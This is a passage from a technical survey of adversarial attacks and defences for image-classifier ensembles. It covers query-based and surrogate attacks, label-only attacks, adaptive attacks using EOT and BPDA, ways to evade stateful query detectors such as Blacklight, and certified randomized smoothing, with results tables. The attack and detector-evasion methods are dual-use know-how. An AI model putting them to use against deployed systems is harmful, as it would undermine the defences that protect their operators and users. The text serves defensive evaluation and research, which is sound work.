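where $O(x)$ is the system's label for $x$ and $S_{O(x)}$ is the surrogate's score for that label. The shifted copies explore the directions in which the surrogate's answer changes fastest. The attacker submits them too, retrains and repeats. *Beware the Black-Box*, by Kaleel Mahmood and colleagues, uses this method with $\lambda = 0.1$ and four rounds. Because the set doubles each time, an attacker who starts with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images needs about 400,000 labels. After that, the attacker can compute adversarial images on the surrogate without sending any more queries.

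### What changes when an ensemble answers

A score-based attacker can still find a useful direction when the defence averages the verifiers' probabilities. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so $\hat{g}$ estimates the direction that changes the ensemble's combined output. The attacker does not need to know that there is more than one model. If the verifiers' gradients point in different directions, they slow the attack but do not prevent it.

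Some denoisers hide the effect of small test steps. For example, reducing the colour depth to 4 bits often turns two slightly different images into the same one, so the system returns identical scores and the estimated gradient is zero. A larger step size $\mu$ avoids this problem, as does Square Attack, because it makes large changes.

If the defence draws a random team for each query, the same image can get different scores on two submissions, and this noise may hide the effect of a small change. But the attacker can average repeated answers, and averaging four times as many halves the noise. An attacker who sees only labels can take a majority vote instead. If each answer near the boundary is right 80 per cent of the time and the draws are independent, the majority of nine answers is right 98 per cent of the time. Random teams can also help this attacker. If 14 of 20 submissions of the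 same image return "4" and six return "9", the attacker has a rough score that a fixed team would not have revealed.

When the system rejects an image, the attacker gets no label but learns that the models disagree and that the image is probably near a boundary. A label-only attack can search for the boundary between an accepted wrong label and a rejection, as it would between two labels. The final image then has to lie further inside the wrong class, which usually requires a larger perturbation. A rejected image is less useful for training a surrogate because it comes back without a class label.

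### Surrogates trained on a defence's labels

Mahmood and colleagues re-tested nine defences with surrogates of this kind. Three combine several classifiers. ADP averages three networks trained to differ in how they spread probability across the incorrect classes. ECOC gives every class a code word, and its four networks predict the bits. BUZz gives each classifier its own secret image transformation and rejects the image unless all the classifiers agree, which makes it the closest of the three to a cross-layer ensemble. ComDefend, another of the nine, uses a single classifier with an autoencoder in front of it, similar to MODEF's denoising layer.

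The surrogate was a small convolutional network. The attacker had between 1 and 100 per cent of the training images, labelled them by querying the defence and then ran standard attacks on the surrogate. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images on which the untargeted version of BIM with momentum failed. These figures are calculated from each defence's published difference from an undefended network. The "no queries" attacker had all the training images with their original labels. BUZz's percentages under attack include images it rejected.

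| Defence | Benign accuracy | No queries | Queries, 1% of images | Queries, 25% | Queries, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8 | 38.4 | 79.3 | 59.7 | 25.9 |
| ADP | 94.3 | 38.5 | 73.1 | 41.2 | 14.7 |
| ECOC | 89.1 | 38.1 | 93.3 | 41.4 | 22.9 |
| ComDefend | 88.5 | 36.4 | 90.2 | 67.5 | 34.3 |
| BUZz, 2 classifiers | 85.1 | 69.9 | 89.6 | 82.8 | 75.2 |
| BUZz, 8 classifiers | 75.7 | 89.2 | 99.3 | 97.1 | 92.6 |

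ADP does worse than a single undefended network at every level of query access. Mahmood and colleagues have no explanation for this. Perhaps averaging brings out what the three networks have in common, which is also what a surrogate learns most easily. Targeted attacks succeeded less often, but ADP was again more vulnerable than the undefended network. The targeted version of the same attack succeeded on about 40 per cent of the images against ADP, 22 per cent against the undefended network and 2 per cent against BUZz with eight classifiers.

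Queries helped the attacker against every defence in the table except BUZz. The attacker who used the system's own labels and the shifted copies cut ADP's accuracy from 38.5 to 14.7 per cent, but did slightly worse against both versions of BUZz than an attacker who had never queried it. Mahmood and colleagues attribute part of BUZz's strength to its rejections, which leave less data for training the surrogate. They discarded rejected images because a surrogate with an extra "rejected" class might steer the attack towards images that the system would reject. They leave open whether a better attack could use those images.

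This protection lowers BUZz's accuracy on benign images. With eight classifiers, it does not correctly label about a quarter of them. MODEF almost never rejects a benign image, so it would label almost every image an attacker sent to train a surrogate model. XEnsemble would withhold more labels, but still far fewer than half.

Meng and colleagues gave their attacker far fewer labels in a test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They tested a version of ATHENA that averages the probabilities from 12 classifiers. The attacker knew the architecture and training settings of the undefended model and collected between 1,000 and 5,000 labels. When BIM could change each pixel by at most 0.01, the attack misled the undefended model on 11 per cent of the images and ATHENA on 8 per cent. With a larger limit, which the paper gives as 0.05 in one sentence and apparently as 0.1 in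 another, the figures were 72 and 60 per cent.

### Label-only attacks on ensembles

Meng and colleagues also ran HopSkipJump directly against ATHENA, on 500 images with up to 5,000 queries each. They measured how close the attack could bring a mislabelled image to the original. With 100 queries, the average $L_2$ distance was about 1.4 times as large for ATHENA as for the undefended model. With 5,000 queries, it was about 16 times as large, and the average $L_\infty$ distance was about 10 times as large. Extra queries brought the images much closer to the originals on the undefended model but made little difference on ATHENA.

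This is the most direct test of an ensemble among these studies, and the result is encouraging. But a ratio doesn't show whether people would notice the change, because a perturbation ten times as large as an invisible one may still be invisible. HopSkipJump may also have missed smaller perturbations because the decision boundary was irregular, not because it was distant. The attack failed on one example, a picture of a baby, even against the undefended model, so 5,000 queries are not always enough for it to work properly. The surrogate attack needed at most 5,000 labels for all its images together, whereas HopSkipJump could use 2.5 million queries on 500 images.

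In *REGroup*, Tiwari, Madan and colleagues (2020) used attacks that need no gradients to test another kind of ensemble. REGroup draws all its voters from one network. For each of the last five layers, it compares the pattern of positive responses with the typical pattern for every class, and does the same for the negative responses. This produces ten rankings of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A class gets 999 points for first place, 998 for second and so on, and the class with the most points wins. This scoring method, called the Borda count, lets a class win without coming first in most rankings.

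On a ResNet-50, REGroup correctly labelled 71 per cent of images after SPSA, which estimates gradients from scores, 50 per cent after the Boundary attack, and 36 per cent after an attack that shifts and rotates the image. It correctly labelled 88 per cent of the benign images that the plain network labels correctly. Tiwari and colleagues take these results as evidence that REGroup does not rely on gradient masking. However, they counted only adversarial images that had fooled the plain network, so that network's accuracy on them is zero, and the attacks seem to have queried that network instead of REGroup. If so, the figures measure how well the attacks transfer to REGroup, and an attacker who queried REGroup itself could do better.

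### Noisy and misleading scores

*Beware the Black-Box* leaves out attacks that only query the system, on the grounds that even slight randomness defeats them. Newer results contradict this for score-based attacks. Javeri and colleagues tested several ways of disguising a single network's scores. The table gives the attacks' percentage success rates on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries per image and the limit of 0.05 per pixel. Bandit estimates gradients and reuses earlier estimates, while SignHunter searches for the sign of each pixel's gradient.

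| Defence | Square Attack | Bandit | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| Random noise on the image | 80.5 | 41.5 | 66.5 |
| Random noise on the raw scores | 64.1 | 47.7 | 38.8 |
| Random rescaling of the raw scores | 47.3 | 25.1 | 21.1 |
| Misleading scores (AAA) | 43.4 | 38.1 | 32.1 |
| Misleading scores (GCD) | 30.7 | 28.1 | 14.5 |

Adding noise to the image affects the answers in a similar way to choosing a denoiser or verifier at random, though different teams may vary the answers more. Square Attack still succeeded four times out of five against this noise. Random teams would need to disturb the scores much more than the noise did to stop the attack, and an attacker could still average the answers.

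GCD, which Javeri and colleagues propose, alters the returned probabilities so that the direction an attacker would estimate from them differs from the true one, but it always keeps the top label. It adds no randomness, so repeated queries return the same answer and averaging them does not help the attacker. On ImageNet, the returned probabilities differ from the real ones by an average $L_1$ distance of 0.58, more than the 0.5 that XEnsemble uses as its threshold for disagreement. The reported confidence would therefore mislead users who rely on it. GCD also has no effect on HopSkipJump or on a surrogate trained on labels, since both use only the top label.

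The tests of GCD against adaptive attackers are not very demanding. On an ImageNet vision transformer, ordinary Square Attack succeeded 34 per cent of the time. The two adapted versions succeeded less often, at 24 and 30 per cent, so neither exposed the defence's weakness.

Diffusion purifiers also add randomness, but the evidence on how well they withstand query attacks is hard to interpret. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8 brightness steps. It reports 89.2 per cent accuracy on benign images, 89.2 per cent after Square Attack and 90.5 per cent after RayS, a label-only attack. Neither attack lowered accuracy, as one would expect if they had queried the undefended classifier. The attacker in this test knows nothing about the defence, but the description does not make clear whether the attacks queried the protected system or the classifier alone.

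### Recognising an attack from earlier queries

A query attack submits many nearly identical images, so the defender can look for it in the system's query history. Blacklight rounds the pixel values, computes short fingerprints for parts of the image and compares some of them with fingerprints of earlier queries. It raises an alarm if too many match. The comparison covers queries from all users, so spreading the attack over several accounts doesn't help the attacker.

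Security cameras also produce many nearly identical images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, by Lee, Fang and Chang, therefore adds a second check. Once the system has found at least 15 similar images, it looks at the probability it gave each one of belonging to the first image's class, and tests whether successive probabilities are correlated. An attack chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so its probabilities tend to drift, while those for frames from a fixed camera should fluctuate without a trend.

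Lee and colleagues mixed the first 50 queries of each attack with 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera frames. The table gives percentages averaged over five attacks, including Square Attack and HopSkipJump.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, attack queries caught | CIFAR-10, false alarms | ImageNet, attack queries caught | ImageNet, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 97 | 31 | 91 | 42 |
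| Blacklight, tuned | 67 | 0 | 54 | 0 |
| Two-stage detector | 100 | 0 | 100 | 6 |

The two-stage detector recognised attacks after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. In Javeri and colleagues' tests, successful Square Attacks took 112 and 134 queries on comparable undefended networks, so the alarm would often come in time. But false alarms could be worse in other settings. As a car approaches a stop sign, the classifier's confidence should rise from frame to frame, which would look much like an attack. Random teams could also make the detector miss attacks by adding noise to the scores and hiding the drift. The defender could avoid this by keeping a fixed team for the detector's records.

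Attackers can also disguise their queries. Lee and colleagues evaded Blacklight by changing one pixel in every fingerprinted section just enough to alter the fingerprint. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), Blacklight caught one existing label-only attack 95 per cent of the time and the others every time, but a new attack with randomised queries evaded it. The two-stage detector makes queries harder to disguise by rounding pixels at random and keeping part of the procedure secret.

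None of this helps much against someone who trains a surrogate on a few thousand different photographs, as ATHENA's attacker did, because those queries look like ordinary use. Papernot and colleagues' shifted copies would be easier to recognise, since each is close to an image the attacker has already submitted.

### A minimum test for a new ensemble

A builder should run query attacks on the complete system, with its denoisers, random choices and rejections switched on. The query budgets below start at those used in the published tests and then increase, because randomness and rejections can slow an attack without stopping it.

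| Attack | What the attacker sees | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | probabilities | 1,000 queries per image, then 10,000 |
| HopSkipJump and RayS | labels and rejections | 5,000 queries per image, then 50,000 |
| Surrogate trained on the system's labels, followed by a strong transfer attack | labels and rejections | 1,000 to 50,000 different images in total |

If the system draws random teams, the builder should also run versions of the first two attacks that submit each image about ten times and combine the answers. The builder should also run every attack on the undefended target model. If Square Attack does not succeed almost every time on that model at the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8 brightness steps, the attack probably has a fault, and a good result for the ensemble would be weak evidence that it works. For label-only attacks, the builder should report both the average distance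 and the share of images for which the attack succeeds within a fixed limit.

An attack should count as successful only if the system gives the final image a wrong label. Mahmood and colleagues score defences that can reject images this way. Rejected queries still count towards the attacker's query budget. The builder should report the repair rate and the flag rate separately, along with the share of benign images the system rejects at the same settings. The number of rejections before each success is also useful, because a long run of rejections could alert the defender.

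If a system with random teams mislabels a benign image once in 100 submissions, an attacker who submits that image 1,000 times will almost certainly get a wrong label without changing a pixel. The builder should therefore also resubmit each final image, perhaps 20 times with new random draws, and report how often the wrong label recurs, then do the same with the unaltered image for comparison.

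## Testing against attackers who know the defence

Wei and Liu also tested XEnsemble on CIFAR-10 against attackers who knew some or all of its models. The pool consisted of the target model and five verifiers, and a team of four voted on each image. The partly informed attacker knew the target model and two verifiers. Wei and Liu ran the three versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack against all the known models at once. The table gives defence success rates in per cent.

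| Models the attacker knows | Team | CW∞, most | CW∞, least | CW₂, most | CW₂, least | CW₀, most | CW₀, least | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | – | 100 | 98 | 99 | 97 | 92 | 91 | 96.2 |
| Target and two verifiers | random | 77 | 85 | 88 | 94 | 74 | 87 | 84.2 |
| Target and two verifiers | fixed | 49 | 58 | 66 | 78 | 47 | 65 | 60.5 |
| All | random or fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

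Drawing the team at random helps a partly exposed system, and a rough calculation suggests that it does so mainly by making weak teams rarer. If the target model belongs to every team, there are ten possible teams, and three of them contain both known verifiers. If the fixed team was one of those three, the other seven would have to defend about 94 per cent of the images to bring the average up to 84 per cent. That 94 per cent is almost as good as the result when the attacker knows only the target model. An attacker who could submit the same image ten times would face one of the three weak teams at least once 97 per cent of the time.

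The size of the perturbation these attacks needed is more informative than the 0 per cent in the last row, because the attacks have no fixed limit on that size and can eventually beat any classifier. Wei and Liu's distance figures appear to be square roots of the $L_2$ distance, because they give 0.93 for FGSM, and changing every pixel value by 0.0156 produces a distance of 0.865, which is 0.93 squared. If so, CW₂ with the most likely class as its target needed an average distance of 0.21 against the target model and 0.53 against the whole pool. Spread evenly over the image, 0.53 is about 2.4 brightness steps per pixel value. Across the six attacks, the distance grew by a factor of 1.7 to 2.7 and the computing time by a factor of 1.1 to 2.4.

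Wei and Liu reply that they ran this test without the denoising layer or using kappa to choose teams. They expect a larger pool to make attacks harder, and suggest adding new models over time so that a fully informed attacker becomes only partly informed. But kappa cannot help in the last row, because it can only choose among models that the attack has already fooled.

In 2019 Liu and colleagues had already conceded that a target model protected by a fixed team "is just another target model", which existing attacks can still beat. They proposed drawing a new team for each query and reported preliminary signs that this helped even against a fully informed attacker. The later result of 0 per cent for random teams contradicts this for an attacker who knows the whole pool.

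### How to build an adaptive attack

To attack several models together, the attacker adds up one penalty per model:

$$\min \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell_j(x') .$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the Carlini–Wagner penalty for model $j$, and $c$ sets the balance between fooling the models and keeping the perturbation small. If the search succeeds, every model gives the attacker's label, so neither a vote nor a check for disagreement among the models can stop the attack.

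If the system also has detectors, the attacker can treat rejection as one more class. Warren He and colleagues do this in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. For a classifier with scores $F(x)_i$ and detectors whose highest output is $D(x)$, positive when at least one raises an alarm, they define the score of the extra class as

$$G(x)_{K+1} = \bigl(D(x)+1\bigr)\,\max_i F(x)_i .$$

When the top score is positive, the extra class is predicted exactly when a detector flags the image. An ordinary attack that targets any other wrong class therefore has to evade the detectors as well.

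Random components make the gradient noisy, so the attacker averages it over several draws:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_{x'}\,\mathrm{Loss}\bigl(f_{r_i}(x'),\, l_x\bigr),$$

where $r_i$ is one draw of the random team, noise or rotation. Researchers call this expectation over transformation (EOT). It requires full access to the models but no knowledge of which draw the system will make next.

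The remaining obstacle is a step with no useful gradient, such as colour-depth reduction. The usual remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real step $D$ when computing the prediction, but replaces it with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. The simplest substitute leaves the image unchanged:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathrm{Loss}\bigl(f(D(x))\bigr) \approx \nabla_z\,\mathrm{Loss}\bigl(f(z)\bigr)\Big|_{z=D(x)} .$$

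This works if $D$ changes images only slightly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that blurring and JPEG compression meet this condition well, while diffusion purifiers do not.

### Do filters prevent a joint attack?

Wei and Liu argue that an attacker cannot optimise an image against XEnsemble's filters and models together, because many of the filters are non-differentiable. This is doubtful for the three filters they used on CIFAR-10, even without BPDA. The median of a window is the value of one pixel in it, or the average of two, so the gradient passes to those pixels. Rotation replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which has an ordinary gradient. Non-local means also takes a weighted average, with weights that vary smoothly with the image. Standard software may not supply these gradients, but an attacker can write a version that does.

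Three years before XEnsemble, Warren He and colleagues had done this for the median filter, including the 2×2 window that XEnsemble uses. For colour-depth reduction they needed no approximation. They attacked the network without the reduction step, restarting from different random points, and checked during the attack whether the network also misclassified the colour-reduced copy of the image. The table gives the average $L_2$ distance of their adversarial images, with and without each defence.

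| Defence | Dataset | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median filter, 2×2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.205 |
| Colour depth, 3 bits | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 |
| Feature squeezing with both | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |
| Feature squeezing, 1-bit colour and median | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Generalist and specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three separate detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

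The attacks on the filters, feature squeezing and the specialists succeeded for every image. On average, the median filter did not make the attack harder, while colour-depth reduction meant the attack needed larger perturbations. Warren He and colleagues judged even these imperceptible.

Combining the two filters with a disagreement test did not produce a stronger defence. The attack on the combination changed images less than the attack on colour-depth reduction alone. Since an image that passes the combined test must almost always fool the classifier after colour-depth reduction too, the attack on colour depth alone was not the best possible. The adversarial CIFAR-10 images also had a lower average disagreement than the originals, 0.168 compared with 0.225, so they looked less suspicious under the combined test. Images made to evade one of the three detectors also evaded another between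 18 and 96 per cent of the time, which helps to explain why using all three gained so little.

These experiments did not include XEnsemble, and Wei and Liu did not attack it with both layers switched on. Its robustness to a full joint attack is therefore unmeasured, but there is no good reason to think its filters would stop one.

### Trained denoisers under the same attack

A neural denoiser is easier to attack than a filter because it already has gradients. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini treated the feature-guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues and its classifier as one network and ran unmodified PGD on it. With changes of at most 4 brightness steps, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0 per cent, and the attack always produced the label the attacker chose. MODEF's denoisers are also ordinary deterministic networks, so the same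 attack applies to them unchanged.

In the same paper, Athalye and Carlini attacked Pixel Deflection, which replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the result. They used BPDA to handle the pixel replacement, and accuracy again fell to 0 per cent. Because the defence is random, they counted a targeted attack as successful only if the system returned the chosen label at least nine times out of ten. Even by this standard, the attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

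Keeping the denoisers secret does not necessarily help. MagNet's designers claimed protection only against an attacker who knows the classifier but not the parameters of the defence, and they trained several reformers from which the system picks one at random. Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked MagNet under those assumptions in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, searched for images that fooled the classifier whichever of the 32 processed them and triggered none of their detectors, and submitted the images to a MagNet with 16 different autoencoders. To leave room for error, they set their own detectors to reject ten times as many benign images as MagNet's detectors did.

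The attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time on MNIST and 100 per cent on CIFAR-10. The average $L_2$ distance rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. These results bear on Wei and Liu's plan to keep adding models, because an attacker who can train similar models does not need the originals. Attacks would probably transfer less well to private verifiers with different architectures than to autoencoders built to the same recipe.

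Carlini and Wagner also beat APE-GAN, a denoiser trained on adversarial images, every time. Their attack found perturbations that the denoiser amplified. The attacked images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals before denoising and 5.8 after.

### One classifier for each transformation

In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020), Liao, Cheng and colleagues studied ensembles built like ATHENA, with a separate classifier for each image transformation. (This Liao did not work on the guided denoiser.) They used MNIST and 72 transformations, of which 14 were reversible, such as shifts, flips and quarter turns, and 58 were irreversible, such as blurring and compression.

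Their first attack makes adversarial images on each classifier in turn, records how often those images fool the others, and then attacks only the classifier whose images transfer best. For the reversible transformations, PGD images transferred between classifiers 60 per cent of the time on average, and this attack reduced the ensemble's accuracy to about 33 per cent. Carlini–Wagner images rarely transferred, with averages between 4 and 14 per cent depending on which classifier they were made on.

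The second attack therefore combines perturbations from all members that still give the correct label, and repeats until every member misclassifies the image or the budget runs out. It reduced the ensemble's accuracy to around 70 per cent with Carlini–Wagner perturbations and 20 per cent with DeepFool. An ensemble that withstands the Carlini–Wagner attack on one member may be much weaker against an attack on all of them.

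Ensembles of classifiers with irreversible transformations kept around 50 per cent accuracy against PGD, roughly ten points more than those with reversible transformations, and adding members made little difference. Liao, Cheng and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from the irreversible transformations rather than the number of models. But the comparison is uneven, because they could not carry perturbations back through an irreversible transformation and so tested those ensembles only with transfer attacks. BPDA might have removed much of the remaining advantage.

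### A voting rule that masked the gradient

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence from 2024, forms its ensemble within a single network. It stacks noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and attaches a small classifier to each of several layers. A rule called CrossMax combines the classifiers' scores. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. It then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers from all of that class's scores, and uses the third-highest resulting value for each class. This is meant to prevent a large error in one layer from deciding the result.

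The defence withstood AutoAttack well, and its gradients looked meaningful because an unlimited attack towards "cat" produced cat-like features. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) still suspected gradient masking and ran two checks. They plotted the loss around an image and found that it was full of spikes, but became smoother when they fixed or averaged out the randomness. They also retrained the last layer so that every test image had an adversarial version nearby. The original evaluation found only 60 per cent of these, although a sound attack should have found them all.

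They then strengthened the attack step by step. The table gives accuracy in per cent with changes of up to 8 brightness steps.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on a copy that averages the scores | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, averaged over randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more steps and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
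| Best of this and a second attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The single change that most improved the attack on CIFAR-10 was replacing CrossMax with a plain average while making the image, and then sending that image to the real system. An attacker can do the same with any voting rule that is hard to differentiate, including a majority vote.

These figures come from a corrected version. In the first version, each stage of the attack measured the perturbation limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the perturbations were up to ten times too large. Stanislav Fort, who had co-developed the defence, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the final images and measuring their perturbations with a separate program. The corrected test used only 100 images, so the true accuracy on CIFAR-10 could be between about 6 and 19 per cent, still far below 62 per cent.

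### Does choosing a model at random help?

The simplest randomised ensemble picks one model for each query. Suppose it has two models, uses each half the time, and the attacker must commit to one image. The table gives the percentage accuracy in each case.

| What the attacker can do to this image | Average of the two models attacked separately | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fool neither model | 100 | 100 |
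| Fool only one of them | 50 | 50 |
| Fool either, but not with the same perturbation | 0 | 50 |
| Fool both with one perturbation | 0 | 0 |

Random choice beats the average member only in the third case. With enough models, voting does better on these images. If an attacker can fool only one of three models at a time, a majority vote is always right, while random choice is wrong a third of the time. Random choice takes less computation, though, because it runs only one model.

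*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives limits on what randomised ensembles can achieve and necessary and sufficient conditions for them to be useful. It also cites a 2020 proof that for every deterministic classifier there is a more robust randomised ensemble. The proof establishes only that such an ensemble exists, so a defender still has to find and train the right models.

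Published tests had made randomised ensembles look more robust than they are. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, prove that testing with the usual adaptive version of PGD can overestimate the robustness of these ensembles. For example, if two models' gradients point in opposite directions, their average is close to zero and the attack stalls, although a step against either model alone would halve the accuracy. Using an attack designed for randomised ensembles, they found the ensembles more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained model.

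Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, come closest to testing a cross-layer defence with random selection. They put a denoising network in front of an already trained classifier and trained only the denoiser, very briefly, on adversarial images. They combined three such pairs and picked one at random for each query. The adaptive attack computes the adversarial image on the classifier without the denoiser, then submits it to the full system.

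The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 brightness steps. The classifiers had gone through adversarial training with the limits in the first column.

| Limit in training | One pair, AutoAttack | One pair, adaptive | Three at random, AutoAttack | Three at random, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 41.0 | 15.2 | 90.8 | 18.2 |
| 4 steps | 56.4 | 32.6 | 89.0 | 35.6 |
| 8 steps | 60.8 | 43.6 | 80.2 | 45.2 |

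Random choice raises the AutoAttack score by 19 to 50 points but the adaptive score by only two or three. In a related test with standard classifiers, the accuracy of the denoiser and classifier stayed above zero even when the attack could turn any pixel from black to white. An attack with that much freedom should always succeed, so the remaining accuracy is clear evidence of gradient masking.

Query attacks did not expose the weakness either. Square Attack reduced a single ordinary ResNet-18 to 1 per cent accuracy, but a random choice among three kept 76 per cent. Standard PGD with full access reduced the same three to 2 per cent. It needed no averaging because the three networks shared an architecture and the same images fooled all of them. Boytsov and colleagues therefore also tried three adversarially trained networks of different types, including a vision transformer. Plain PGD left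 these with about 65 per cent accuracy, but AutoAttack's version for random defences left 29 to 47 per cent, slightly less than the networks' average when each was attacked separately.

MODEF draws a team of models that vote, rather than a single model, so its answers should vary less from query to query. It poses the same evaluation problem, however, because a good score under a standard attack could come from real robustness or from the changing teams disrupting the attack.

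### Diffusion purification under adaptive attack

Diffusion purifiers are harder to test than other denoisers. They change images too much for BPDA to work well, so the attacker needs gradients through the whole chain of denoising steps. There can be several hundred steps, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. Early tests avoided this with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the steps while working backwards, but Nguyen and colleagues point to evidence that this method can overstate robustness.

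In the more recent procedure, PGD averages the gradient over 20 random runs of the purifier at every step. The evaluation uses only 512 test images to keep the computation manageable. Even so, 100 PGD steps with 20 runs each require 2,000 purifications per image. At DiffPure's 4.13 seconds per ImageNet image, running them one after another for all 512 images would take about 49 days, not counting the extra time for gradients.

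*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how much the measured accuracy depends on the effort put into the attack. Its first attack on a diffusion purifier used a U-net as a stand-in for the purifier and had practically no effect. The second used 100 PGD steps and took two days on two A100 processors. Accuracy over the last 50 steps averaged 28.1 per cent, or 19.9 per cent after allowing for images the model got wrong even without an attack, when its accuracy was 70.7 per cent. The result fluctuated from step to step because a purifier sometimes misclassifies an image by chance. The paper describes this attack as limited, so a better one might reduce accuracy further.

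By 2026 researchers were also purifying what AI agents see, such as web pages. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested two transformations that need little computation on these inputs. When the attacker did not know about them, accuracy was 40.0 per cent with JPEG compression and 39.6 per cent with added noise. An adaptive attack reduced these figures to 8.3 and 12.1 per cent. The samples were small, but the confidence intervals with and without the adaptive attack do not overlap.

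### What a defender can prove

All the results so far depend on how good the attacker was. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that holds against every attack up to a certain size, even if the attacker knows the whole system. It adds Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, classifies them all and returns the most common label.

Suppose a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies gets label A. An attacker who moves the image by a perturbation $\delta$ also moves the cloud of noisy copies, but if $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds largely overlap. In the worst case, the share of votes for A falls to

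$$\Phi\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and 90 per cent of the votes, the guaranteed radius is 0.32. With 99 per cent it is 0.58.

The defender can only estimate $p_A$ from a finite sample and must use a cautious lower bound. The guarantee therefore holds with high probability rather than certainty, and the sample size limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, a bound with 99.9 per cent confidence gives a radius of only $3.8\sigma$, or 0.95 for $\sigma = 0.25$. If the lower bound on $p_A$ is below one half, the system returns no label.

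The proof makes no assumptions about the classifier, so the classifier can include a denoiser. This helps because ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images. Denoised smoothing cleans each noisy copy with a denoiser trained on Gaussian noise of the same strength, then labels it with an existing classifier. Diffusion models and MODEF's Gaussian denoisers are also trained to remove Gaussian noise. DiffPure also adds noise and removes it, but one run gives a single answer without a vote count, so it provides no guarantee about the label.

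An ensemble can replace the classifier in the same way. In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) train five networks by distillation on images with different amounts of noise. The system combines their predictions by either a weighted average, which favours the networks with higher certified accuracy, or the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the five predictions. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for $\sigma = 0.25$. Certified accuracy is the percentage of images that the system labels correctly and for which no perturbation up to the given $L_2$ radius can change the label.

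| Method | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One smoothed network | 76 | 59 | 37 | 22 |
| Older weighted ensemble (SWEEN) | 77 | 61 | 46 | 30 |
| CEAR, geometric median, equal noise | 79 | 65 | 51 | 31 |
| CEAR, weighted average, varied noise | 76 | 63 | 49 | 36 |

Ensembles certify more images than a single network does. At a radius of 0.5, the older ensemble certifies nine percentage points more and the best version of CEAR 14 more. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, CEAR's weighted version certifies 20 per cent of images at a radius of 0.4 with $\sigma = 0.125$, compared with 8 per cent for one network. The gain is smaller on MNIST, where a single network certifies 93 per cent at a radius of 0.5 and CEAR certifies 96 per cent. CEAR takes about five times as long as one network.

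A radius of 0.5 is similar to the distances at which the adaptive attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10: 0.45 on average against MagNet, 0.53 for one attack on XEnsemble's whole pool, and 0.60 against feature squeezing. CEAR provably classifies about half the images correctly at such distances.

The usual limit of 8 brightness steps per pixel value is much larger, because changing every value by that much gives an $L_2$ distance of 1.74. At a radius of 1.75, Sadig and colleagues certify 10 per cent of the images with $\sigma = 1$, but the system labels only 47 per cent of unattacked images correctly at that setting. With $\sigma = 0.5$, they certify 8 per cent and the system labels 68 per cent of unattacked images correctly.

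Attacks from AutoAttack succeeded 46 per cent of the time against CEAR with changes of up to 0.03, and 97 per cent against a single smoothed network. This comparison favours CEAR, because the attacks on it targeted one of its networks at a time and had to transfer to the others, while the attacks on the single network were made for that network. CEAR's noise also serves partly to hide gradients, but neither this nor the uneven comparison affects the certificates.

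### The best adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training is the main alternative without a proof. It looks for network weights $\theta$ that minimise the loss on the worst perturbation within the limit:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,\,l_x)} \;\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{Loss}\bigl(f_\theta(x'),\, l_x\bigr).$$

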